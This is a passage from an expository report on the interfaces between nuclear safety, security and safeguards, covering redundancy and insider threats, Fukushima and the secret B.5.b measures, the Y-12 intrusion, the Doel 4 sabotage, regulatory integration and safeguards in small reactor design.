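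Other specialists were more critical of Sagan's argument. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, thought that redundancy in Sagan's sense had little relevance to nuclear security and preferred an approach informed by estimates of risk. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argued that Sagan had exaggerated the pitfalls of redundancy.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, put Sagan's three mechanisms into a computer simulation in which officials keep hiring guards until security seems good enough. Security rose at first, then fell because of infiltrators, and shirking made the fall worse. Overcompensation did not make security fall, but it left the system more exposed to infiltrators. These results depend on Ghaffarzadegan's assumptions that infiltration becomes easier as the guard force outgrows the managers' ability to supervise it, and that this ability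 stays constant. The simulation therefore shows that Sagan's argument is coherent and that managers who hire more guards should also hire more supervisors. It cannot show where security begins to decline at a real plant.

Bunn suggested measuring this by comparing how guard forces of different sizes perform in mock attacks. That would be better than choosing a formula, although guards who know they are being tested are less likely to shirk.

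### Redundancy against insiders

Redundancy protects less well against an insider than against random failures. In the invented cooling system, a mechanic with keys to both pump rooms can disable both pumps in a single shift, and the second pump adds only a few minutes to his work.

The usual defence is the two-person rule, under which nobody may enter a sensitive area alone. Bunn thought a larger guard force makes this rule easier to follow, and noted that Russian guards of nuclear weapons work in threes. Suppose that one employee in a hundred is willing to commit sabotage. If people are paired at random, the chance that both are willing is about 1 in 10,000. But if such an employee has one chance in ten of being paired with an accomplice, because he recruits friends or arranges the shifts, the chance rises to 1 in 1,000.

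The rule can also fail when both people are honest. In 2004, thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where two managers had to work together to open the vault. The thieves kidnapped both managers' families and forced the managers to help. Bunn and Sagan report that about 10 per cent of the crimes in one database involved insiders conspiring together. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts, nobody rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

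The insiders may be the guards themselves. In another database, which covers thefts from guarded sites outside the nuclear industry, guards committed 41 per cent of the insider thefts. These figures may not apply to nuclear plants, which vet guards more carefully than most warehouses do, but they give some support to Sagan's worry about accomplices.

There is evidence of shirking too. American nuclear plants required workers to report suspicious behaviour by colleagues, which in theory made every worker a backup for the background check. Sharif Mobley worked at five plants between 2002 and 2008 and told other union members to look out "if a holy war comes", but apparently none of them reported it. He was later arrested in Yemen for alleged involvement with al-Qaeda. Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. Before the attack, two offices of a federal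 counter-terrorism task force each believed the other was monitoring his messages to a foreign extremist. Bunn and Sagan chose these cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how often a second observer catches a problem.

Redundancy helps more against insiders if no single person can reach every layer. A plant can assign separate crews to pumps A and B and give each crew keys only to its own rooms. Separate crews are also less likely to make the same mistake on both pumps, which improves safety. The reactor operators still need access to all the rooms in an emergency, so the plant can give them a way in that sets off an alarm whenever they use it.

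## 2011 to 2014: what Fukushima and the Doel sabotage showed

By the end of 2010, operators of American reactors were legally required to manage safety and security together, and INSAG had set out how any plant could do it. Over the next four years, an accident in Japan, a break-in at an American weapons site and sabotage in Belgium tested the reasoning behind this requirement, although the requirement itself did not apply at any of the three sites.

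### B.5.b and the Japanese regulator

Section B.5.b of the NRC's February 2002 security order dealt with the loss of a large part of a plant to fire or explosion. According to the task force the NRC set up after the Fukushima accident, the section had come to require that each plant be able to cool its fuel without the site's electricity network. Operators had to find extra sources of water, ways to lower the pressure in the cooling systems so that the water could get in, and ways to limit a release of radioactive material. They also had to be able to add water to the pools of used fuel or spray it over them. The NRC endorsed the industry's guidance on these measures in December 2006, almost five years after the order.

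The NRC kept its guideline secret because it feared that terrorists would benefit. A plan for saving a wrecked plant also shows which equipment the operators most need. But the NRC briefed Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), whose officials visited in 2006 and 2008. According to The Japan Times' *NRC briefed NISA on contingencies Tepco in dark* (2012), the Americans did not let the visitors read the guideline, take notes or discuss it with outsiders, including the companies that ran Japan's reactors.

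NISA complied, though its officials did discuss the matter among themselves. The Nuclear Regulation Authority, which replaced NISA, has released 222 pages of documents on the briefings and these internal discussions. One official, Tatsuya Taguchi, said in 2012 that he thought an aircraft attack on a Japanese plant was highly unlikely.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid. A tsunami then flooded the plant's emergency generators, its seawater pumps and much of its battery power. The cores melted in the three reactors that had been running, hydrogen explosions wrecked three reactor buildings, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

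Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, which interviewed 1,167 people and reported its findings in *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012). The commission wrote that "the accident may have been preventable" if NISA had passed the B.5.b measures on to the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and TEPCO had adopted them. It gave this as an example of the regulators' reluctance to learn from abroad. That is a little harsh on NISA, given the conditions the Americans had set. But NISA could have asked the NRC for permission to tell the companies, or required portable pumps and batteries without saying where the idea came from.

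The secrecy was also incomplete. TEPCO's review *How Did We Come to Know about B.5.b?* (2012) lists the public clues that its staff had missed. An American research institute released a report on coping with disasters beyond a plant's design in December 2006. The US government published a version of the regulation in April 2008. A public study of used-fuel storage recommended water sprays that would work even if the pool or the building over it were badly damaged. The National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety and Security* (2016) adds that a long NRC security review delayed the study's public version, which omitted or reworded classified passages but kept all the findings and recommendations.

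TEPCO made this list with hindsight, when it was trying to show that it had learned its lesson. The clues would have been much harder to connect beforehand, but they show that an engineer who followed the American debate could have asked NISA what was behind it.

### Would B.5.b have helped?

The measures would have suited the accident in principle. Without power, Fukushima's operators could not run the normal pumps or read most of their instruments. They needed to get water in and to vent the containment, which means letting steam out before the pressure damages it. The American guideline recommended that plants always have the training and equipment to vent by hand in a total blackout. At 12:06 a.m. on 12 March, the plant's director ordered his staff to prepare to vent Unit 1. They opened the valves at about 2:30 p.m., after working by flashlight, in rising radiation, from a manual with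 missing diagrams.

The case is weaker for Unit 1 than for the other two reactors because of the timing. The times in this table come from the commission's chronology, which takes the start of core damage from TEPCO's computer analysis.

| Reactor | Core damage began | Time after the tsunami | Crews began to inject fresh water or seawater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 11 March, 6:50 p.m. | 3 hours | 12 March, 5:46 a.m. |
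| Unit 3 | 13 March, 10:40 a.m. | 43 hours | 13 March, 9:25 a.m. |
| Unit 2 | 14 March, 7:20 p.m. | 76 hours | 14 March, 7:54 p.m. |

At Unit 1, faster venting on 12 March would have come too late to save the core. To prevent the damage, crews would have had to connect portable equipment within about three hours, on a site covered in debris and still shaken by aftershocks. The commission also suspected that the earthquake had caused a small leak in the reactor's cooling system, which would have left them less time.

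Units 2 and 3 had some cooling for much longer because pumps driven by the reactors' own steam kept working. The last of these at Unit 3 stopped at 2:42 a.m. on 13 March, nearly seven hours before crews began injecting fresh water. At Unit 2, staff concluded at 1:25 p.m. on 14 March that the steam-driven pump had stopped, and crews began injecting seawater six and a half hours later. Portable pumps and batteries, with people trained to use them, could have shortened both gaps.

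But the equipment would first have had to survive the tsunami. The American guidance called for storing it at least 91 metres from whatever a fire or explosion might destroy, but not for protecting it from floods or earthquakes. It also called for only enough equipment for one reactor. At Fukushima the tsunami washed away vehicles and heavy machinery, and three reactors needed help. The explosion at Unit 1 also disrupted work on the others, so a failure at Unit 1 would have made it harder to use the equipment on the other reactors.

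The commission also concluded that, given the poor training and preparation, nobody could have changed the course of events once the plant had lost all its power. This is compatible with its statement about B.5.b, which concerns what TEPCO could have done years earlier. The commission treated preparation as decisive in both statements, but neither shows that the American measures would have been enough.

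Ordinary flood protection would have been a more reliable remedy. *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Acton and Hibbs, 2012) describes the Tokai-2 plant, about 100 miles to the south, where the same tsunami caused flooding. Its owner had recently built a wall around two pits that held seawater pumps and had started to seal the gaps around the pipes. Water entered the unfinished pit and disabled a pump that cooled one emergency generator. The finished pit stayed dry, and the pumps for the other two generators kept working. Without the upgrades, the plant would almost certainly have lost all three.

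None of this depended on secret information. In 1999 a storm flooded part of the Blayais plant in France, and the French regulator ordered improvements at all 19 French nuclear power stations. Japanese specialists knew about Blayais but did not rigorously re-examine their own flood defences. NISA and TEPCO had also known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the Fukushima site could cut off all its power. NISA nevertheless told operators they did not have to consider a long blackout, and asked them to write the justification for this. Companies that resisted open warnings about tsunamis might well have resisted a secret warning about terrorists.

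B.5.b equipment would therefore probably not have saved Unit 1. It would have had a reasonable chance of limiting the damage at Units 2 and 3, but only if TEPCO had taken the terrorist threat more seriously than it had taken the tsunami risk.

### The same gap in the United States

The NRC had not combined safety and security either, although it had written B.5.b itself and so faced no secrecy barrier. Its safety rule on blackouts required every operating plant to cope for four to eight hours without alternating current, which drives the large pumps. The guidance for the rule covered high winds and heavy snow as causes of a blackout, but not earthquakes or floods. Under security, however, the NRC was planning for a longer loss of power, because the analysis behind its fire and explosion requirements showed that an attack could cause a prolonged blackout.

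After Fukushima, the task force recommended applying the security approach more widely. A plant would have to cope for eight hours with as little staff action as possible, then for 72 hours with portable equipment, until more equipment arrived from off-site storage. Operators would have to protect the on-site equipment from the kinds of events that might make it necessary. The NRC turned much of this work into a regulation, *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019).

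American plants may also have had weaker protection than B.5.b's reputation in Japan suggested. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, describes in *NRC Document Details the Secret History of Nuclear Industry Stonewalling After 9/11* a dispute over igniters, which burn off hydrogen before it can build up and explode. In 2006 the NRC apparently decided, partly for security reasons, to require two types of plant to promptly obtain extra power supplies for the igniters. The Nuclear Energy Institute objected and asked for a private meeting with the commissioners. The group infers that the industry got its way, although the record does not show whether the meeting took place.

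The B.5.b case is good evidence that safety and security staff should compare the disasters they plan for, because equipment bought for one kind may be useful in another. It is weaker evidence about the effects of secrecy, since the NRC had access to its own files and still did not consider using the same approach against floods until 2011.

### What the accident taught security planners

Fukushima showed that losing power and cooling water for long enough can destroy a reactor that has already shut down. Kim and Kang (2012) warned in *Where Nuclear Safety and Security Meet* that terrorists who got into a plant and disabled its safety systems could cause a similar accident.

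Security specialists already chose vital areas by asking which combinations of failures would stop the cooling, and the accident gave them a real example of several combinations at once. Fukushima had several outside power lines, but they came from only two substations, and the earthquake put both out of action. A plant's own guards cannot protect a distant substation, so security planners have to assume that outside power may already be gone when an attack begins. They also have to consider how repair crews would reach damaged equipment while attackers might still be on the site. However, the tsunami hit every reactor at once, which a small group of attackers would find hard to do.

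Kim and Kang proposed better protection for emergency power supplies, more security for control rooms, and containment buildings at new plants strong enough to withstand an aircraft crash. They wanted regulators to require joint planning throughout a plant's life, and the IAEA to write design standards that covered both accidents and threats. They also encouraged governments to invite IAEA advisory teams to review physical protection.

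The National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014) called for more reliable battery power, venting systems, communications and instruments, including those for security monitoring. A blackout that disables the reactor operators' instruments may also disable the guards' monitoring equipment. The academies' second report, in 2016, covered safety and security together and revisited the earlier recommendations on used fuel.

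The wider response treated safety and security more separately. In their 2023 report for the IAEA, the chairs of AdSec and INSAG wrote that Fukushima had led to a broad re-examination of safety, and the September 2001 attacks to renewed attention to security. They added that the two fields had mostly acted independently of each other.

### The intrusion at Y-12

The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons. It planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012. In the early hours of 28 July that year, three people cut through three fences and defaced the building that holds its highly enriched uranium, but did not get inside. The first guard to arrive noticed them only when they walked up to his vehicle to surrender.

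The U.S. Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) found that one contractor ran the site, including its cameras and alarms, while another supplied the guards under a separate government contract. The guard contractor had raised many concerns about a new $85 million security system, but the site contractor's project manager put off dealing with many of them.

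Repairs had also fallen behind, partly because maintenance staff were busy installing the new system. A camera covering the place where the intruders entered had been out of service for about six months. Y-12 did not class its cameras as critical equipment, although a similar weapons plant in Texas did. When equipment failed, managers sent a guard to look instead, and one federal official said such substitutes could become permanent because of cost. Federal officials believed they could not order the contractor to make repairs while a substitute was in place.

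One failure involved maintenance as well as security. Guards heard the intruders hammering on the wall but assumed they were workmen, who they said often came at night without warning. The office that scheduled such work said it had a procedure for approving it with the guards' contractor, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two accounts. If the guards were right, the site did not routinely warn its security staff about such work, as American power reactors must.

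In its letter to the main contractor, which Oak Ridge Today quoted, the government blamed "an inappropriate Y-12 cultural mindset" and a severe lapse of discipline. The official who wrote the letter worried that the same problems might exist elsewhere in the site's work. Afterwards the government put the main contractor in charge of the guards.

This supports putting one manager in charge of everything that protects a site, as INSAG had recommended, but responsibility at Y-12 was divided mostly within security. The intrusion did not test how guards and safety engineers work together in an emergency. A single contractor could also have neglected the cameras, especially while the government was rating the site as one of its better performers.

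### Doel 4

Doel 4 is a reactor in northern Belgium, then run by the company Electrabel. On 5 August 2014 somebody opened a valve without permission and drained the oil that lubricated its steam turbine. The plant shut down automatically, but the turbine was seriously damaged. The Belgian regulator, quoted in Industrial Info Resources' *Sabotage Shuts Belgian Nuclear Plant*, said a deliberate manual action had probably caused the leak. According to Power Engineering's *Electrabel confirms Doel 4 nuclear power plant sabotage* (2014), Electrabel said no outsiders had entered the plant, which pointed to somebody with legitimate access.

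VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism* reported that the repairs would cost an estimated 30 million euros. Power Engineering reported that Electrabel could lose 40 million euros a month in income while the reactor was shut down. The shutdown lasted about four and a half months, so repairs and lost income together may have come to around 210 million euros. Belgium was already short of generating capacity and had to buy electricity.

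According to the regulator, the incident did not endanger workers or the public (World Nuclear News, *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action*). The turbine is in the non-nuclear part of the plant, and the emergency systems that cool the reactor do not need it. Acton and Hibbs had noted in 2012 that the plant had three backup diesel generators and three more in bunkers. As far as is publicly known, the saboteur did not touch any of this equipment. The incident therefore shows that separating the turbine from the reactor's emergency cooling limits the harm someone can do at the turbine, but it is not evidence that the safety systems would have withstood a direct attack by an insider.

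The valve was a safety measure that let staff quickly empty the oil into an emergency reservoir in a fire, according to the Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion*. Firefighters need such a valve to be easy to open, but that also makes it easy to misuse.

Electrabel responded mainly by restricting access. Its *Doel 4* lists many more cameras, extra locks on major installations, areas closed to staff, stricter access controls and training in security culture. The regulator also planned stricter safety and security measures for all Belgian nuclear power stations, according to The Brussels Times' *The AFCN imposes stricter security measures for Belgian nuclear power stations*. These steps are reasonable after sabotage by an apparent insider, but they risk repeating a problem American operators had in the 1980s, when locks hindered staff who urgently needed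 equipment. A joint review would check whether a fire crew could still drain the oil in time. A control-room alarm triggered when the valve opens could help with both sabotage and emergency access. The oil took 37 minutes to drain, so someone might have had time to close the valve.

The head of Belgium's threat analysis thought the saboteur had prepared for a long time, and said investigators were concentrating on terrorism. The criminal investigation ended after seven years without a conclusion. Because the culprit was never identified, nobody can say whether better background checks, attention to a disgruntled colleague or a two-person rule would have prevented the sabotage.

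The Doel sabotage shows a limit of using safety models to decide what to guard. A turbine is unlikely to rank high on a list of vital areas, but the sabotage of one left Electrabel without the use of its reactor for more than four months.

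## 2015 to 2026: how far regulators and standards have merged

In April 2009, a few weeks after the NRC issued its rule on managing safety and security together, an IAEA task force proposed a more ambitious change. The agency publishes its safety standards and security guidance in separate series. The task force, a joint group from AdSec and the commission that oversees the safety standards, concluded that safety and security were equally important and envisaged eventually merging the two series under a single Commission on Safety and Security Standards.

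That gave integration a goal that outsiders could check. In their 2023 report for the IAEA, AdSec and INSAG wrote that the agency had not yet reached that goal.

### Two series of publications

One IAEA department handles both safety and security, and an internal committee looks for interfaces, the points where a measure for one field helps or hinders the other. People drafting a document in the safety or security series can also consult specialists in the other field, but the two series still go through different bodies.

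| | Safety standards | Security guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Main documents | Requirements | Recommendations |
| Committees that support the drafting | Five, plus the Commission on Safety Standards | One |
| Approval | The Board of Governors approves all requirements | The head of the department approves everything except the top document, which goes to the Board |
| Force | Voluntary for states | Voluntary for states |

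How a document is approved affects how much weight it carries. Safety requirements have the collective backing of the governments on the Board, while most security guidance has the backing of one senior official. AdSec and INSAG added that the various parties put more effort into the safety process than the security one.

If the safety committees revise their advice on fire exits in a way that makes the doors easier to open from outside, the coordination process should alert security specialists, who may get the text changed. But the security advice on doors is in another document, which a different committee revises on a different timetable, and a plant engineer has to read both.

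Merging the two top documents would not be simple either. The safety document contains general principles, most of which also apply to security. The security document lists what a state needs to have. Security also involves some duties that safety does not, such as making nuclear theft a crime and searching for missing material. AdSec and INSAG concluded that a merged text would still need a separate list of this kind.

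Joint texts are possible on narrower subjects. The IAEA's code of conduct on radioactive sources, such as those used in hospitals, covers both safety and security. It is not binding, but more than 140 states have told the agency they will follow it as far as they can.

AdSec and INSAG repeated only part of the 2009 proposal. They recommended a long-term strategy for a comprehensive set of standards and thought a common drafting process would probably work better and use fewer resources. They also wanted one glossary, joint methods of assessing risk, training in which each profession teaches the other, and more public information about security.

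Progress has been greatest on the glossary. The IAEA issued one covering both safety and security in 2022, before the advisers' report. Yet its *Regulatory Oversight of the Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2024) still cites the older, safety-only glossary and lists the safety standards and security guidance as separate series. Officers from the agency's safety and security divisions produced this publication together, which is a modest form of integration. Its experts met between November 2018 and May 2020, so it was not a response to the 2023 recommendations.

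The IAEA announced the 2023 report in *New Publication*, which highlighted the experts' call for a "change of attitude" and an integrated culture among national institutions but did not mention a common drafting process. Member states have likewise asked for coordination. In 2018 the General Conference asked the agency to keep helping states deal with the interfaces, according to the IAEA's 2021 account of a meeting on the subject. The agency can do this without merging regulators or standards.

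### One regulator or two

National regulators have gone further than the IAEA in combining the three fields. AdSec and INSAG observed that more and more countries are setting up a single body for safety, security and nuclear material accounting. They thought this might make coordination easier, but left the choice to each country. Even a single regulator has to work with the police, intelligence agencies and customs, and the two groups considered it unrealistic for a regulator to have its own law enforcement force.

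Hungary reorganised its system at the end of 2015. The Hungarian Atomic Energy Authority now oversees safety, security, safeguards, radiation protection and emergency planning. Specialists from all the relevant sections must agree before it issues a licence, and joint working groups discuss conflicts. But a power plant still needs separate licences for operation and physical protection, and the national police help judge whether the response forces are adequate.

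The authority also changed when the two fields meet. A company planning a new plant must ask the authority to define the design basis threat, and the authority recommends doing this when applying for site approval. The application describes the reactor, the terrain, the routes attackers could take to reach the site and the land available. Safety and security staff therefore have to work together before the layout is fixed. The Hungarian authority reported that the new requirement had been very useful in the project to add reactors at Paks.

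The British regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, has concentrated on making its expectations for safety and security alike. In 2017 it published principles for assessing security that closely follow its older safety principles. Its staff changed the concepts only where necessary, and many operators could meet the security principles by extending their existing safety arrangements. The regulator also has a team trained in subjects such as radiation protection and the effects of explosions, which checks the lists of vital areas that operators submit.

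Better organisation cannot remove one conflict between safety and security. Testers would have to attack a plant's control systems to find out whether hackers could take them over, but attacking a live system could endanger the plant and breach its safety licence. Safety and security inspectors have been working with computer specialists on a method for deciding what they can test.

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission judges each plant in a single assessment of 14 areas, including radiation protection, waste, security and safeguards. It will not license a plant with poor security, even if the plant is safe. It discusses security in closed session but reports publicly each year on all 14 areas.

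Sweden merged its nuclear safety inspectorate with its radiation protection institute in 2008. The new regulator found that people still handled safety, security and radiation protection separately, although the law required plants to consider all three. It decided to rewrite its rules around one Swedish term, *strålsäkerhet*, which has no exact English equivalent. The new rules start from the functions a plant must preserve and the accidents or attacks that could threaten them. The top level of these rules dates from 2018, ten years after the merger, when the regulator had yet to write the rules for power plants.

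A single regulator does not guarantee that staff in the two fields talk to each other. At the 2018 IAEA meeting, attended by more than 120 people from 64 states, some participants reported that staff could work in isolation within one regulator as well as between two. Decision-makers might then not understand how their decisions affected the other field, and operators might copy this division in their own companies. Some participants also complained that a regulator may prescribe exact measures in one field and only set goals in the other, which confuses the companies that must follow both.

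France and Australia have two regulators. The IAEA's 2024 report recommends that countries in this position sign joint commitments explaining how they will manage interfaces and coordinate their inspections. It also praises an unnamed radiation safety authority that set up an informal working group with the other bodies involved in physical protection, although no law required it to. Such a group can work well, but it may not survive the departure of the people who run it.

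The number of regulators therefore probably matters less than whether officials must consult a security specialist when approving a safety change, and a safety specialist when approving a security change. A single regulator can make this a routine internal step, while two regulators need an agreement and someone to notice if either stops following it.

### What regulators ask plants to do

In 2017 the Western European Nuclear Regulators Association (WENRA) set up a task force of safety and security experts to identify the subjects on which the two groups need to consult each other. The task force searched national and international rules and reports of past events. WENRA's *Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2019) lists 13 of these subjects at operating plants, including staff training, computer systems, plant modifications and escape routes. The association of European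 security regulators endorsed the report.

Some of the advice is specific. If an electric door control fails, a mechanical backup should keep the door secure, but only where this does not harm safety. Staff should record every safety and security event and examine each one for lessons in both fields. When something goes wrong, everyone should treat the cause as unknown until they have confirmed it.

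Plant modifications need particular care because they can weaken security. The IAEA's 2024 report gives the example of a new conduit for electric cables, which may leave a hole in a security barrier. Construction machinery may also give a waiting attacker an opportunity. A line about security on the engineers' checklist could prevent both problems at almost no cost. A repair ordered by a safety inspector can also weaken security. The IAEA's experts suggested that regulators tell the operator which requirement it has failed to meet and let it find a solution that suits both safety and security.

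Joint exercises are hard to arrange. An exercise can only test how a plant deals with a radioactive release after an attack if the guards fail to stop the attackers. The plant may then fall short of the regulator's expectations for that part of the exercise. Participants at the 2018 meeting also said it was difficult to get enough staff, and senior managers, to take part.

They thought that designers still often consider security too late. Deinken made the same complaint about American plants in 1974.

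Most of the European advice comes from existing documents, including Finnish, German and British rules and IAEA publications. The task force therefore collected what regulators considered good practice and did not test whether plants that follow it have fewer conflicts.

### The evidence that joint management works

The case for joint management is based on expert judgement and the experience of individual countries. None of the reports from 2019 to 2024 compares results in countries with one regulator and countries with two, or at plants before and after a reform.

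The best material is in the 2024 report's five national case studies, on Canada, Hungary, Pakistan, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They show that the arrangements are workable and describe in some detail how they operate. But staff of all five regulators contributed to the report, and they had little reason to dwell on failures. All five countries also have a single regulator, so the case studies do not show whether France, which does not have one, manages conflicts any worse.

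IAEA review teams, which visit at a country's invitation, provide a more independent view. They have praised regulators that always have both safety and security experts review plant modifications, and one that trains its resident safety inspectors to notice security problems. But the teams judge procedures and do not measure how often a security barrier has delayed an operator.

Good evidence would be hard to get because serious conflicts are rare. The NRC's reviews between 1986 and 1992 found potential safety problems at only 2 of 50 sites, or 4 per cent. If joint management halved this rate, a study would need about 1,100 sites under each arrangement to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, but the world has only about 440 power reactors.

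Researchers could instead count more frequent events, such as modifications that engineers had to redo because nobody had consulted the security staff. They could also measure how long operators take to reach vital equipment before and after a reform. Hungary's reorganisation would have suited such a study if the authority had collected the figures beforehand. American plants would be harder to study because they are not required to record their assessments.

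### The case against merging

Participants at the 2018 meeting said that their views were not a consensus and that some states intended to keep their existing arrangements rather than merge them. There are several reasonable grounds for this.

Secrecy could spread from security to safety if the same officials handle both, because the easiest way for them to avoid a leak is to restrict everything. The restrictions that stopped NISA from telling Japanese companies about B.5.b show how this could harm safety.

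But separate regulators do not solve this problem. Some countries must publish safety reports that describe a plant's layout in detail, which would help a saboteur whichever office wrote them. The IAEA's experts therefore proposed that officials decide what to withhold based on whether it would help an attacker, regardless of where it came from. A single regulator can be fairly open. Canada's publishes yearly findings that cover security, and the United Kingdom's publishes its security principles. AdSec and INSAG also thought that security specialists would benefit from sharing more information, so working alongside safety staff might make them more open. A cautious official may still classify too much, so a single regulator should give someone the job of arguing for publication.

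Safety, the larger and older profession, may also dominate security. It has most of the committees in Vienna, and Hungarian law gives it priority over every other consideration. In some countries, officials at first treated security culture as a branch of safety culture. Canada's regulator uses "safety culture" to mean both unless it says otherwise. WENRA's task force included security experts but still arranged its interfaces under the headings of the association's safety rules. AdSec and INSAG accepted that a separate security culture had been necessary when countries first needed to strengthen security, but they thought it was time to bring the two cultures closer together.

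This concern is well founded, but a separate regulator protects the weaker profession only if the government gives it enough money and staff. The British regulator has instead encouraged its security inspectors to gain qualifications similar to those of its safety inspectors, and reports that this has raised the standing of security work.

Merging could also dilute expertise. The IAEA's experts warned that common rules can become too general to be useful, and noted that regulators have tended to alternate between harmonising and specialising. Safety and security specialists may also use the same phrase, such as "defence in depth", to mean different things. Hungary's authority found that one inspector can check both safety and security at small sites that use little radioactive material, but that power plants are too complex for this. Safety and security inspectors examine computer systems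 and emergency plans together, but otherwise keep to their own fields.

Finally, a merger may blur accountability. If a single regulator neglects security, no other authority has the knowledge or the duty to object, whereas a separate security regulator could at least object in its own name. The Senate criticized the AEC on similar grounds in 1974.

Two regulators can also each assume that the other is dealing with a problem. At Y-12, repairs waited when responsibility was divided between two contractors. A single regulator can limit the risks of merging by giving each field its own senior official and budget, and by naming one person to settle disagreements. This would preserve much of the separation that opponents of merging value and cost less than running two agencies.

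### The NRC's rules under revision

In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations and issue final rules by November 2026. The order covers the reactor security rules and the plant inspection programme, and calls for the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens and concentrate on credible risks.

An agency that revises its safety and security rules at the same time has an unusual opportunity to remove conflicts between them, but it could also create new ones. Section 73.58 applies to plant operators, not to the NRC's own rule changes.

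Suppose NRC security staff propose allowing fewer guards at plants with an extra cooling system, because attackers would have to destroy more equipment. Meanwhile, safety staff propose to stop requiring the extra system, because it hardly reduces the risk of an accident. Either change might be reasonable alone, but a plant that made both would have fewer guards but no longer have the equipment that justified the reduction. The NRC would notice this only if the people drafting the two rules compared their assumptions.

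## Since 2008: bringing safeguards into reactor design

Most of the joint arrangements that countries have made since 2001 cover only safety and security. Safeguards have been harder to include, mainly because they put the state itself under inspection, whereas in security the state defines the design basis threat and sends reinforcements. *Safety, Security and Safeguards from a Regulatory Perspective* (2023), published by the SMR Regulators' Forum, a group of national regulators, says that in safeguards "the adversary is the operator and State".

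This makes cooperation awkward, because a government with something to hide could cite security secrecy as a reason to keep an inspector out of a locked room. INSAG left safeguards out of its 2010 report on interfaces.

Sanders, Pope and colleagues (2015), in *Interfaces among Safety, Security, and Safeguards (3S)*, traced most of the conflicts to access. Safety and security staff try to keep people away from nuclear material, while inspectors need to reach it. All three groups need information about the material, but security staff restrict who may see it. The researchers, most of them from Argonne National Laboratory in the US, marked where each clause of the IAEA's model safeguards agreements might help or hinder safety and security. Inspections with advance notice could help both, while unannounced inspections could conflict with both. The accounting reports that a state sends to the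 IAEA could help safety but conflict with security, presumably because they show what material is where. The researchers acknowledged that these ratings were subjective, so they are more useful as a checklist than as a measurement.

They also noted that plant operators have little experience of safeguards and designers even less. Designers can hardly plan for inspectors' needs if they have never had to learn about them.

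### Japan's initiative at the G8

In 2007 the Japan Institute of International Affairs set up a taskforce on nuclear energy under Tetsuya Endo, a former Japanese representative to the IAEA. According to the institute's *Atoms for a Sustainable Future* (2009), the taskforce gave the foreign ministry 13 recommendations in January 2008, including one to adopt a "Three S" concept covering safety, security and safeguards. Japan chaired the G8, a group of eight large economies, that year. At their July summit in Hokkaido, the G8 leaders called the three regimes fundamental principles for the peaceful use of nuclear energy and launched a Japanese initiative based on them. The institute says no earlier G8 leaders' declaration had included all three.

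The G8's *International Initiative on 3S-Based Nuclear Energy Infrastructure* (2008) was for countries new to nuclear power, which were interested in it because of climate change and energy security. The United States and France had built their safety, security and safeguards systems one at a time, but a newcomer would have to set up all three at once. The initiative credited the term "3S" to IAEA guidance for such countries. It promised to share good practice, exchange information, identify difficulties and run joint projects voluntarily. It did not oblige regulators or reactor designers to change anything. According to a leaked American cable from that December, published in Scoop's *Cablegate*, Japan proposed a five-year framework as a follow-up, with voluntary reports from members and the IAEA in the first two years.

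By 2015 there were training courses, workshops and university classes on 3S, but Sanders and colleagues found that most published work still dealt with only two of the regimes at a time, and seldom with safety and safeguards together. However, one of the IAEA's design requirements was that designers integrate safety measures, security measures and the state's system for accounting for nuclear material so that none compromises another.

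Britain had meanwhile put safety, security and safeguards under one regulator, starting in 2007. At a 2013 conference reported in the European Nuclear Society's *Ensuring Safety, Security and Safeguards in Nuclear Power* (2013), the deputy chief inspector, Mark Bassett, said that the real difficulty was cultural, not legal. A licensing manager from the reactor builder Westinghouse said that integrating even safety and security was a challenge because the company wanted to keep its standard design. Other companies that hope to sell one reactor design in many countries could be just as reluctant to change it.

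### Cameras, seals and data links

Small modular reactors (SMRs) usually produce up to 300 megawatts of electricity, less than a third of the output of many large plants, and companies intend to build them as modules in factories. Many exist only as designs, which are still cheap to change. In older plants, builders often added security and safeguards equipment after engineers had settled the layout. The SMR Regulators' Forum, which national regulators formed in 2014, agreed on 28 positions about how to avoid this.

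The SMR Regulators' Forum says that the IAEA will not use surveillance systems designed for domestic security. The reason is that an operator who controls the cameras could also control the pictures. The designer therefore has to find room for separate sets of cameras for guards and inspectors that don't interfere with each other. Other equipment is easier to share if the IAEA and the developer agree on it early enough. Readings from the inspectors' seals and radiation monitors may also help safety and security staff.

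An inspector uses a seal to check that nobody has opened a container since the last visit. This only works if the container has somewhere to attach the seal and the inspector can reach it. Operators may want to stack small fuel elements to save space, but this could block the view from above that inspectors at existing plants partly rely on to identify used fuel.

The needs of inspectors and security staff conflict more directly over data links. The IAEA may need to receive measurements from a remote reactor, while the plant's computer specialists may want no outside connection. The regulators suggested one-way communication between a plant's security zones as a defence against hackers. A similar link could let measurements out without letting commands in, although the data would still need protection on the way.

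Access controls can also slow inspectors down. A plant may keep some rooms locked for security and rarely open them, and guards may close off more of the site during an alert. The designer has to give inspectors a way in or another way to check the material, such as a sensor inside the room.

Security and safeguards overlap most in accounting for nuclear material. The records that can reveal theft, including theft of small amounts over time, are also used to prepare the declarations that inspectors check. The regulators therefore want designers to plan one accounting system that serves both.

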